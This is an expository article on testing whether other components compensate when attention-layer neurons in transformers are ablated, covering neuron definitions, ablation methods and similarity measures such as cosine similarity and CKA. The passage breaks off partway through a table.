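# Testing whether other neurons take over when attention neurons are switched off, using the similarity of attention outputs

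## Neurons in an attention layer and what taking over would mean

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers, which move information from one token to another, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. To find out what a small part of the network does, researchers often switch it off (ablation) and compare the network with and without it.

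Switching off part of a network sometimes makes almost no difference to its output, possibly because other parts have taken over the missing part's work. One way to test this in an attention layer is to switch off chosen "neurons", compute how similar the layer's output is before and after, and take high similarity as a sign of takeover. Whether that inference holds depends on what a neuron is in an attention layer and on what "taking over" means, and neither term has one agreed definition.

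### How an attention layer computes its output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a running sum. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer applies a linear map to this vector, computes an output from the result, and adds that output back to the vector. The stream itself does no processing. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

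Let $X$ be the layer's input, with one row per token. The layer multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token:

$$Q = XW_Q, \quad K = XW_K, \quad V = XW_V.$$

Queries and keys settle which tokens information comes from, and values hold the information itself. The layer combines them as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^T$ contains one score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector, keeps them from becoming extreme when the vectors have many entries. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into non-negative weights that sum to 1. Multiplying these weights by $V$ gives each token a weighted average of the values of the tokens it attends to.

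A layer runs several copies of this computation side by side. Each copy is a head, with its own small matrices and typically 64 or 128 coordinates. The usual description places the heads' results next to each other in one long vector and multiplies that vector by a further matrix, the output projection $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting $W_O$ into one block per head turns the same calculation into a sum:

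$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \sum_h A_h\, X W_V^h\, W_O^h,$$

where $A_h$ is head $h$'s matrix of softmax weights. No head needs another head's result. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, carry the split down to single coordinates. Writing $O_h = A_h V_h$ for a head's result before the output projection,

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \sum_h \sum_j O_h[:,j]\; W_O^h[j,:].$$

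For a given token, coordinate $j$ of head $h$ supplies one number, which scales a fixed row of $W_O$. The attention output is the sum of these scaled rows. According to *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023), Llama-7B, a 2023 language model with 32 layers, has 32 heads of 128 coordinates in each attention layer. Each of its attention outputs is therefore a sum of 4,096 scaled rows.

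"Attention output" can refer to the concatenated head outputs before the projection $W_O$, where each coordinate belongs to exactly one head, or to the vector after it, where each coordinate mixes contributions from all heads.

### Why "neuron" fits an attention layer badly

In an MLP, "neuron" has a clear meaning. Neuron $k$ takes the dot product of its input weights with the token's vector, applies a non-linear activation function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies a fixed output vector by the result. The activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages meaningful features to line up with single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call a basis with this property a privileged basis.

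Attention also has a non-linear function, the softmax, but it acts on scores between tokens, never on individual coordinates of the query, key or value vectors. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it doesn't really make sense to look at the "neurons" of these vectors.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) explains that replacing a head's value matrix $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and its output matrix $W_O$ with $M^{-1}W_O$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves the product $W_V W_O$ and the model's output unchanged. Suppose a head has two value coordinates, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with output rows $o_1$ and $o_2$, so that it adds $v_1o_1 + v_2o_2$ to the stream. An equivalent head has coordinates $v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$, with output rows $(o_1+o_2)/2$ and $(o_1-o_2)/2$. Deleting the first coordinate leaves $v_2o_2$ in the original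 head but $(v_1-v_2)(o_1-o_2)/2$ in the rewritten one. Switching off neuron 1 can therefore have different effects in two models that behave identically on every input. MLP neurons can be rewritten in far fewer ways. Li and Shen list reordering them and, in gated MLPs, rescaling one of the two branches.

Queries and keys have the same freedom, since an opposite change to $W_K$ can cancel a change to $W_Q$. Many current models restrict this freedom with rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that one can still rotate and rescale the two coordinates within each pair. So in these models, a pair of query or key coordinates is a better candidate for a natural unit than a single coordinate. Rotary encoding doesn't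 change the values, so their coordinates can still be mixed freely.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any measured quantity that changes when the weights are rewritten without changing the model's function describes those particular weights, not the model. This applies to ablating one attention coordinate. The ablation is still well defined for the weights one actually has, and the algebra does not prevent training from concentrating a function in one coordinate.

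Kadir and colleagues looked for such concentration in five Qwen and Gemma models as they copied a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They trained simple detectors to recognize this task from the activity of a whole head or of one coordinate, and scored them by AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). In one model, a single coordinate reached 1.000, as good as the full head. In another, the coordinate whose removal did the most damage reached only 0.665, while the full head again reached 1.000. On an independent dataset, the single-coordinate detectors scored below chance in three of the five models, while the head detectors scored at least 0.971. The detectors measure what can be read from a coordinate rather than what it does for the model, but the variation between models is a reason not to assume that one coordinate is a meaningful unit.

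One newer design gives each attention coordinate its own non-linear function. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested layers that multiply each coordinate of a head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from its input. The gate sits between the value and output projections, which would otherwise be two linear steps in a row. Because it prevents the free mixing described above, "neuron" fits these coordinates better than those in a standard attention layer.

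Analyzing whole heads instead of neurons doesn't entirely settle the matter. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports on transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The tasks constrained only the heads' combined contribution, and the way that contribution was split among heads did not have to follow the factors.

### What different authors mean by an attention neuron

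The broadest definition in use comes from research on multilingual models. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) defines a neuron as a single row or column of any parameter matrix. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, and for attention they work out the case where the neurons are columns of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call each row or column of those three matrices an "attention neuron", by analogy with the MLP.

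Whether a neuron is a row or a column of the weight matrix changes what zeroing it does. With the formula $V = XW_V$, a column of $W_V$ produces one coordinate of the value vector, so zeroing the column deletes that coordinate. A row belongs to one coordinate of the residual stream, so zeroing the row stops the values from using that coordinate of the layer's input. Some authors, including Cui and colleagues, write the multiplication the other way round, which swaps rows and columns.

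Yu and Ananiadou define an attention neuron as one column of a head's output matrix, scaled by a coefficient computed with the matching row of the value matrix. They also use the swapped notation, so in the notation above this is a row of $W_O$ paired with a column of $W_V$. Kadir and colleagues call one coordinate of a head's output a neuron. In the original design, where each head has its own value matrix, both definitions give the same units, one for each column of $W_V$.

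The two definitions give different neuron counts in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values. The baseline model of Qiu and colleagues has 32 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, each with 128 coordinates. Each layer therefore has 512 columns in $W_V$ and 4,096 output coordinates, so each value column feeds eight output coordinates. "We removed 100 value neurons" could then mean removing 800 output coordinates or only 100, depending on the definition.

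Here an attention neuron is one column of $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, or equivalently one coordinate of the query, key or value vector that the column produces. Removing a value neuron removes content from the layer's output, while removing a query or key neuron changes the attention weights between tokens.

### Four ways for nothing to happen

*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* scores a neuron's importance by the distance between its layer's output vectors with the neuron on and with it off. A small distance counts as evidence that the neuron hardly matters for that input. But it could also mean that the neuron did matter and something else took over when it was switched off. The distance alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because at least four different situations can leave either the layer's output or the model's final answer nearly unchanged.

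| Situation | The removed neuron | The other components | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Contributes nothing on the tested inputs | Do what they did before | The neuron responds only to Thai, and every test sentence is English |
| Small share | Contributes a little | Do almost exactly what they did before | The neuron supplies a thousandth of the layer's output |
| Static redundancy | Carries information that others carry too | Still carry it, unchanged | Two neurons both encode that the subject is plural, and later layers need only one of them |
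| Compensation | Contributes something the model uses | Change in a way that offsets part of the loss | A later head that added a weak plural signal adds a strong one after the removal |

Only compensation, also called self-repair in the literature, involves a reaction to the removal. For a single neuron, the default guess should be that its share is small. If all 4,096 coordinates in a Llama-7B attention layer contributed equally, each would supply about 0.02 percent of the total, and removing one would change little whatever the others did. The situations can also overlap. A neuron may contribute a little on most inputs, contribute nothing on some, and carry the same information as another neuron on the rest.

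People most easily mistake static redundancy for a takeover. In static redundancy, the model already holds the same information in more than one place, so no neuron has to change what it does when another is switched off. Kadir and colleagues describe earlier findings of "degenerate" knowledge neurons, groups that all carry the same fact, so the model can still recover it after losing any one of them. They suggest the same explanation for their own attention heads, where two ways of ranking neurons agreed, in three of their five models, on which head mattered but not on which coordinate inside it.

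Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if components A and B do the same job, removing either has a small effect and removing both has a large one. How much A matters then depends on whether B is present, so no single removal can measure it.

A backup is a component that matters little in the intact model and much more once another component is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can receive exactly the same score as an irrelevant component under any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model. Calling a neuron "idle" is therefore provisional, since it might become active after damage elsewhere in the model.

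One component substitutes for another if its output restores the downstream effect lost when the other was removed. A component can change after an ablation without restoring that effect, and two components can produce similar outputs without being interchangeable. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) treats substitutability as depending jointly on the removed component, the candidate replacement and the input, so how well one component substitutes for another may vary between inputs.

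Saying that "other neurons took over" means that other components changed in response to the removal and that this change restored what was lost. Evidence for it has to include a measurement of those other components. Heads in the same layer work in parallel from the same input, so within a single run of the model, removing a neuron from one head cannot change another head in that layer unless the two share weights. Any reaction has to come from later in the network.

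### Early experiments on removing heads

The idea that attention has a lot of spare capacity goes back to two 2019 papers, both about whole heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took a trained English–French translation model and set the output of one head at a time to zero, without retraining. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the half of the model that processes the source sentence), only 8 made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, when removed, and 4 of those removals improved the score. Most layers also worked about as well with only one head, but some did not. Reducing the last layer of attention between decoder and encoder to its best head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points from a baseline of 36.05.

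Michel and colleagues called a head "redundant given the rest of the model" whenever performance held up without it. That label covers all four situations in the table, and they did not measure how the remaining heads behaved. When they removed heads cumulatively from the whole network, in order of estimated importance, they could take out about 20 percent in the translation model and 40 percent in BERT, an early language model, before performance dropped sharply. If every individually dispensable head had been idle, they could have removed far more at once. Many heads must therefore have been contributing small shares or compensating for one another, but the test cannot distinguish between the two.

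In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) attached a gate to every encoder head in an English–Russian translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates. The model lost only 0.15 BLEU when 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed. The last heads removed tended to be those with recognizable functions, such as attending to the neighboring word or linking a verb to its object. But the encoder's weights were still being trained, so the surviving heads could have learned new functions. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder to prevent it from taking over the lost functions. Their result shows that a small set of heads is enough after readjustment, not that the original model could have done without 38 heads.

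*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical paper, has since reproduced the pattern in a simplified attention model trained on data with a known number of hidden features. With certain variants of softmax, training left roughly one necessary head per feature, and pruning could remove most of the extra heads with little loss in performance.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers began measuring how the remaining components behave after others are removed, and found that some of them respond. According to Gong and colleagues, a study of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to complete a sentence found backup heads that become important once the main ones are removed, and McGrath and colleagues then described such self-repair more generally as the Hydra effect. These findings were direct evidence of compensation, which the 2019 experiments could not have provided. They came from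 removing heads and whole layers, so they do not by themselves show that removing single attention neurons prompts the same response.

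## Switching attention neurons off

Chen and colleagues use the attention formula to derive directly how removing an attention neuron affects its own layer. They do this for value, query and key neurons in a single head, before the output projection.

### Value neurons

Write $A$ for the matrix of attention weights, so that the head's output is $AV$. Zeroing column $k$ of $W_V$ fills column $k$ of $V$ with zeros. The queries and keys stay as they were, so $A$ does not change. With $V'$ for the value matrix after the removal, the output changes by

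$$AV - AV' = A(V - V').$$

The matrix $V - V'$ is zero everywhere except in column $k$. Multiplying by $A$ mixes tokens only within each column, so the head's output changes only in column $k$, and the change is $AV[:,k]$. Every token therefore loses coordinate $k$ of the head's output and keeps all the others.

Chen and colleagues score a value neuron by the length of $AV[:,k]$, which does not include the output projection. Two value neurons with equal scores can therefore affect the residual stream very differently if one has a much longer row of $W_O$. Their score for MLP neurons does include the corresponding row of the output matrix, so scores for the two kinds of neuron are not on the same scale.

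The results also depend on where in the layer the numbers are set to zero. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was supposed to remove one head from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention output after the output projection, where every coordinate already contains contributions from all heads. Huang compared this with zeroing the slice before the projection, on a task where the model had to complete a repeated sequence of words. The two versions' estimates of how much each head mattered were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap. The same mistake is possible with single neurons, because coordinate 17 after the projection is a coordinate of the residual stream and has no special connection to value neuron 17.

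Researchers also differ in the tokens at which they ablate neurons. Kadir and colleagues zero a neuron at every token, which also stops later layers from using its contribution at earlier positions. Later layers can still use that contribution if the neuron is ablated only at the last token.

### Query and key neurons

The product $QK^T$ is a sum with one term per coordinate, so zeroing column $k$ of $W_Q$ takes exactly one term out of the attention scores:

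$$\Delta S = \frac{Q[:,k]\,K[:,k]^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

For token $i$ attending to token $j$, the lost term is $Q[i,k]\,K[j,k]/\sqrt{d_k}$. The softmax then computes new weights from $S - \Delta S$. Each row of weights still sums to 1, so any attention one token loses goes to others. This can change every coordinate of the head's output, but the output remains a weighted average of the same value vectors.

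Zeroing column $k$ of $W_K$ removes the same term. In the basic design, removing query neuron $k$ of a head therefore has the same effect as removing key neuron $k$. Once one is removed, removing the other changes nothing, so finding no further damage after the second removal would not show whether other neurons had taken over.

Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so removing a key neuron that has the same value for every token has no effect, however large that value is. For the same reason, replacing a key neuron's values with any constant, such as their average, has the same effect as replacing them with zero. This is not true of query neurons, because a query neuron fixed at its average still adds more to the scores of tokens with a high value in the matching key coordinate.

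Cui and colleagues describe the impacts of query and value neurons as functionally equivalent in their method, because they measure both by the size of the change in the attention output. Changes of the same size can still differ in kind, since switching off a value neuron deletes a coordinate of the output, while switching off a query neuron shifts the average toward other tokens.

A head still produces output after all its query and key neurons are removed. Every score becomes zero, so the head gives equal weight to every token it can see and outputs the average of their values. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes an ablation of this kind on two heads that seemed to help a model interpret ambiguous words. It also describes a second version, which reset the query and key matrices to their values from the first step of training, so the heads still computed scores but with almost untrained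 weights.

Another method removes directions, which are combinations of coordinates, instead of single columns. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports results from this method for models trained on sequences of brackets. On average, removing 8, 16 or 32 directions from the queries and keys lowered the attention weight on the token the model needed to track by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89, respectively. Removing directions from only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops. These removals could also delete other information that shares the same directions, so the drops do not show that one piece of information was responsible.

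### What grouped-query attention and rotary encoding change

In grouped-query attention, each query neuron belongs to one head, but the heads in a group share their key and value neurons. Removing query neuron $k$ therefore changes one head's attention, while removing key neuron $k$ changes the attention of the whole group. Removing a value coordinate from only one head requires zeroing it in that head's output, as Kadir and colleagues do, instead of changing the weights.

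Rotary position encoding, which rotates query and key coordinates in pairs, breaks the symmetry between queries and keys in another way. Take a query pair $(q_1, q_2)$ and a key pair $(k_1, k_2)$, and let $\varphi$ be the difference between their rotation angles, which depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Leaving out the scaling factor, the pair contributes

$$\cos\varphi\,(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2) + \sin\varphi\,(q_2k_1 - q_1k_2)$$

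to the score. Removing $q_1$ takes away $q_1k_1\cos\varphi - q_1k_2\sin\varphi$. Removing $k_1$ takes away $q_1k_1\cos\varphi + q_2k_1\sin\varphi$. The two removals generally differ unless $\varphi$ is zero. Removing both coordinates of the pair restores the symmetry, since the whole contribution then disappears whichever side one removes it from. Fixing a key neuron at a constant is also no longer the same as zeroing it, because the rotation turns the constant into something that varies with position.

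Chen and colleagues' formula omits rotation, although the models they studied include the Llama and Qwen families, which use rotary encoding. The formula is exact for coordinates deleted after the rotation, but zeroing a column of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ deletes them before the rotation.

### A removal that only looks harmless

Suppose a head has two query-key dimensions and a token attends to two tokens. The attending token's query is $(3,3)$, the keys are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and the values are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Without the scaling factor, the first key's score is $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 = 6$ and the second's is 0. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity with the intact output, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

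| Dimensions removed | First key's score | Weight on first key | Head output | Cosine with intact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 | (0.998, 0.002) | 1 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 | (0.953, 0.047) | 0.999 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.709 |

Removing one dimension leaves the output almost unchanged, and removing the second changes it a lot. The second dimension added 3 to the score both before and after the first removal, so there was no compensation, although the change in output could make it look as if the second dimension had taken over from the first.

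The first removal looked harmless because the softmax was saturated, with nearly all the weight already on one token. With two tokens, the weight $w$ changes with the score at a rate of $w(1-w)$, which is about 0.0025 at a weight of 0.998 and a hundred times higher, 0.25, at a weight of 0.5. The intact head's score was far higher than needed to saturate the softmax, so halving it changed the weight little. This is static redundancy, since both dimensions raised the same token's score and either was enough to give that token nearly all the weight.

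With a smaller query, $(0.5, 0.5)$, the softmax is not saturated. The weight on the first key falls from 0.731 to 0.622 and then to 0.5, in roughly equal steps, and the cosine similarities are 0.981 and 0.908. The two dimensions are as interchangeable as before, but the first removal is now easier to see. High similarity after removing a query or key neuron may therefore reflect how concentrated the attention was. Comparing the scores before the softmax would reveal the loss, because the first removal halves them in both versions of the example.

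Accuracy can similarly hide damage. GPT-2 Small answered 99.5 percent of Huang's copying questions correctly, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which still varies when accuracy is near its maximum.

### Choosing a replacement value

A neuron can be switched off by setting its value to zero. Mean ablation instead replaces the value with the neuron's average over many inputs, and resampling replaces it with the neuron's value on a different input. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) added peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value, estimated by sorting its values into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest bin.

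They tested these methods on coordinates of the heads' outputs before the output projection, which correspond to value neurons. The language models included OPT 1.3B (2022) and Mistral 7B (2023). They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10 percent until none were left, and repeated this with three random selections. At each step they measured how well the model predicted the next token in 100,000 tokens of text. The table shows the results with half of the neurons ablated. Higher accuracy and lower loss are better.

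| Method | Replacement value | Mistral accuracy (%) | OPT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | None | 60.05 | 2.24 |
| Peak | Most common value | 51.30 | 2.93 |
| Mean | Average value | 49.71 | 3.09 |
| Zero | 0 | 48.03 | 3.19 |
| Resampling | Value from a random input | 17.93–27.01 | 4.26–4.89 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in both models, and resampling did by far the most. The gaps between peak, mean and zero ablation were small, and for OPT the gap between mean and zero was smaller than the variation between random selections. In a vision transformer, however, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss once 90 percent of the neurons were switched off.

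A short calculation explains part of this pattern. Let a neuron's value have average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the test inputs. The average squared distance between the original value and its replacement is

- $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ for zero ablation,
- $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation,
- $2\sigma^2$ for resampling from the same kind of input.

Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention neurons had values centered near zero. For these neurons, zero and mean ablation are almost the same, and resampling changes the value more. Their resampling was also unusually harsh, since the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. But the size of the change cannot fully explain the damage, because peak ablation did less damage than mean ablation even though its average squared distance from the original values is never smaller.

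Mistral kept about 85 percent of its accuracy when a random half of these neurons were switched off. The experiment did not track how the remaining neurons behaved, so it does not show whether they compensated. The result could be explained equally well if each neuron contributes little, or if several neurons already did the same job before any were switched off.

### When zeroing and resampling disagree

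For a neuron whose average is large compared with its variation, the same calculation predicts the opposite ranking, so zeroing should have a much larger effect than resampling. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a clear case among MLP neurons. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz picked twelve neurons that had strong effects when zeroed and measured the margin, which is how much higher the model scored the correct option than the wrong one.

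Zeroing the twelve neurons cut the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. On ten new questions, zeroing the same twelve cut it by 24 percent. By the usual standards, these neurons mattered for answering the questions. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Mean ablation had almost no effect either.

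The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by 0.12. Zeroing therefore changed their values about twenty times as much as resampling did. The model relied on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about any particular question.

Both results are correct because zeroing tests whether the model depends on the neuron's output at all, while resampling tests whether it depends on the information that output carries about the specific input. Here, resampling changed very little that other neurons could have replaced, so its small effect is not evidence that they took over.

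The two methods sometimes agree. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that needed two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For neurons in Qwen3-1.7B chosen by their zeroing effect, zeroing lowered the margin by a median of 131 percent and resampling from other questions lowered it by 137 percent, so these neurons did vary in ways that mattered for the question. A fall of more than 100 percent means that the model came to prefer the wrong answer.

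Yavuz's evidence concerns MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt. Constant signals may be less common among value neurons, because Pochinkov and colleagues found that many of them have values centered near zero. For the minority they found centered elsewhere, the choice between zeroing and resampling could matter just as much.

### When zeroing improves the result

*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responded selectively to one of six emotions or four rhetorical devices. Zeroing these neurons raised the model's accuracy for eight of the ten categories, by as much as 10.67 percentage points for humor, and lowered it only for surprise and sarcasm. If the model needed the neurons to recognize a category, its accuracy should have fallen.

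Zheng and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have increased because groups of neurons have complementary functions, and other pathways became more dominant after the zeroing. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure whether any other neurons changed. Compensation alone would also be more likely to bring accuracy back toward its original level than to raise it above that level. The zeroed neurons may instead have been pushing the model toward wrong answers. Removing a few heads also improved translation in the 2019 experiments.

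They also tried a form of mean ablation, and accuracy rose for seven categories. They replaced each ablated neuron's value with the average of the other neurons in the same layer on the same input. Unlike the value used in ordinary mean ablation, this average could still carry some information about that input.

Their own method weakens neurons instead of deleting them, and it lowered accuracy for all ten categories. But it also selects neurons by a different rule, and it strengthens the intervention whenever accuracy on the development data has not fallen. Accuracy also dropped on separate test data, so the drops were not just caused by fitting the development set. Still, because the method searches for an intervention that does damage, its results cannot show that compensation hid the damage before.

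### Finding the least harmful constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt a model. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing adds misleading information, for example by making the model treat the input as a different one or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows what the component contributed.

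To keep spoofing as small as possible, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_a(x), M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. In practice, gradient descent adjusts $a$, starting from the component's average. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants.

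Li and Janson applied optimal ablation to attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, it caused 11 percent as much damage as zeroing, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement values, not from the missing information. However, the best constant is tuned to the test inputs, so it may understate the damage by supplying a useful default for that task.

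The constant that harms the model's predictions least is not necessarily the one that changes the attention output least. Because the attention output is linear in a value neuron's activation, the constant that minimizes the average squared change in the output is the neuron's mean activation. Switching from zero to mean ablation can therefore make the outputs more similar by this measure, even if no other neuron changes its behavior.

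### Holding later attention fixed

Removing a component changes the input to every later layer, including the queries and keys that decide where later heads attend. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to remove a head, which differ in whether later attention weights can change. A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets everything afterward change. A pattern-preserving ablation runs the model twice. The first run is intact and records all attention weights. The second zeroes the head's output but forces every head to use the recorded weights, so later heads receive different values but cannot attend to different tokens.

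A pattern-preserving ablation therefore prevents later heads from recovering the missing information by attending to other positions, but later MLPs can still compensate. In a model made only of attention layers, fixing the patterns makes every head linear, so the ablation subtracts all the terms that contain the removed head. This no longer holds when the model has MLPs. Olsson and colleagues point out that an MLP might rely on two heads but work reasonably well with one, or that removing a head might disrupt MLP neurons merely by shifting their usual input.

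Comparing the two ablations shows how much of an effect depends on changes in later attention. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) used both to remove heads one at a time from small language models, then measured how well the models' predictions still matched human reading times. The two ablations gave similar results, which suggests that changes in later attention had little effect on that match.

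Query and key neurons affect the model only through their own layer's attention weights, so restoring the recorded weights in that layer would completely undo the ablation. For these neurons, one can instead fix the attention patterns only in later layers. For value neurons, fixing the patterns does not affect the output of the layer that contains them, as long as earlier layers are unchanged.

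## Measuring how similar two attention outputs are

Running a model twice on the same text, once intact and once with some attention neurons switched off, produces two attention outputs for every token. Researchers usually summarize how similar the two outputs are with a single number, but each of the common measures ignores a different aspect of how they differ.

### Three measures

Let $a$ be a token's attention output in the intact model and $a'$ its output after the ablation. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

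$$\cos(a,a') = \frac{a\cdot a'}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the length of either vector, so an ablation that halves the whole output leaves the similarity at 1.

The relative L2 change is the length of the difference between the two outputs divided by the length of the original, $\lVert a-a'\rVert / \lVert a\rVert$. Halving the output gives 0.5. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure is sensitive to changes in length, but a value of 0.5 could mean that the output shrank, grew or turned.

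Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, works on whole sets of outputs. Put the intact outputs of many tokens into the rows of a matrix $Y$ and the ablated outputs into $Y'$, and subtract each column's average. The linear version is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Y,Y') = \frac{\lVert Y'^{T}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F\,\lVert Y'^{T}Y'\rVert_F},$$

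where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tokens have the same arrangement relative to one another in both sets. Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling all the outputs leaves it unchanged, though stretching some directions more than others does not.

CKA ignores rotations, which makes sense for comparing separately trained networks, because their coordinates don't correspond. For ablations this is a drawback, because the later layers keep their weights and would respond differently to a rotated output. Ignoring shifts is also a drawback, because zeroing a value neuron that has the same value for every token shifts all the outputs equally. CKA then stays at 1 even if the model depends on that constant, as it did on the MLP neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment.

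CKA also weights the largest directions of variation very heavily. If the coordinates of the centred outputs are uncorrelated, deleting some of them gives a CKA of $\sqrt{1-g}$, where $g$ is their share of the sum of squared variances. A coordinate with ten times the variance of another therefore counts a hundred times as much. *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives an example with synthetic data in which the sizes of the principal components (the directions of greatest variation, in order) fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Removing only the largest one lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273, close to the formula's value of 0.276.

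Deleting small components has the opposite result. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured difference from the original layer exceeded the normal difference between two networks trained from different random starting points. CKA reached that threshold only after they had removed 97 percent of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

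Small samples can also inflate CKA. When there are far more coordinates than tokens, random vectors are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated sets have nearly the same arrangement and CKA approaches 1. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, report an average CKA of 0.9997 between Mistral-7B's representations of English sentences and their French counterparts. They used only tokens that both sentences shared, with a minimum of three per pair, so the high value may be due more to the sample size than to the languages. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no unbiased estimator and propose a related distance that does.

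### The score that a plain deletion produces

For zeroed value neurons, one can calculate the cosine similarity in advance. Take the concatenated head outputs before the output projection, and let $f$ be the fraction of the squared length $\lVert a\rVert^2$ that the deleted coordinates held. The other coordinates stay the same, so $a\cdot a' = \lVert a'\rVert^2 = (1-f)\lVert a\rVert^2$. Therefore

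$$\cos(a,a') = \frac{(1-f)\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert\cdot\sqrt{1-f}\,\lVert a\rVert} = \sqrt{1-f}.$$

The difference $a-a'$ contains only the deleted coordinates, so the relative L2 change is $\sqrt{f}$. The table shows both formulas applied to a layer with 4,096 coordinates, assuming the deleted ones are of average size.

| Coordinates deleted | Fraction $f$ | Cosine similarity | Relative L2 change |
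|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 0.070 |
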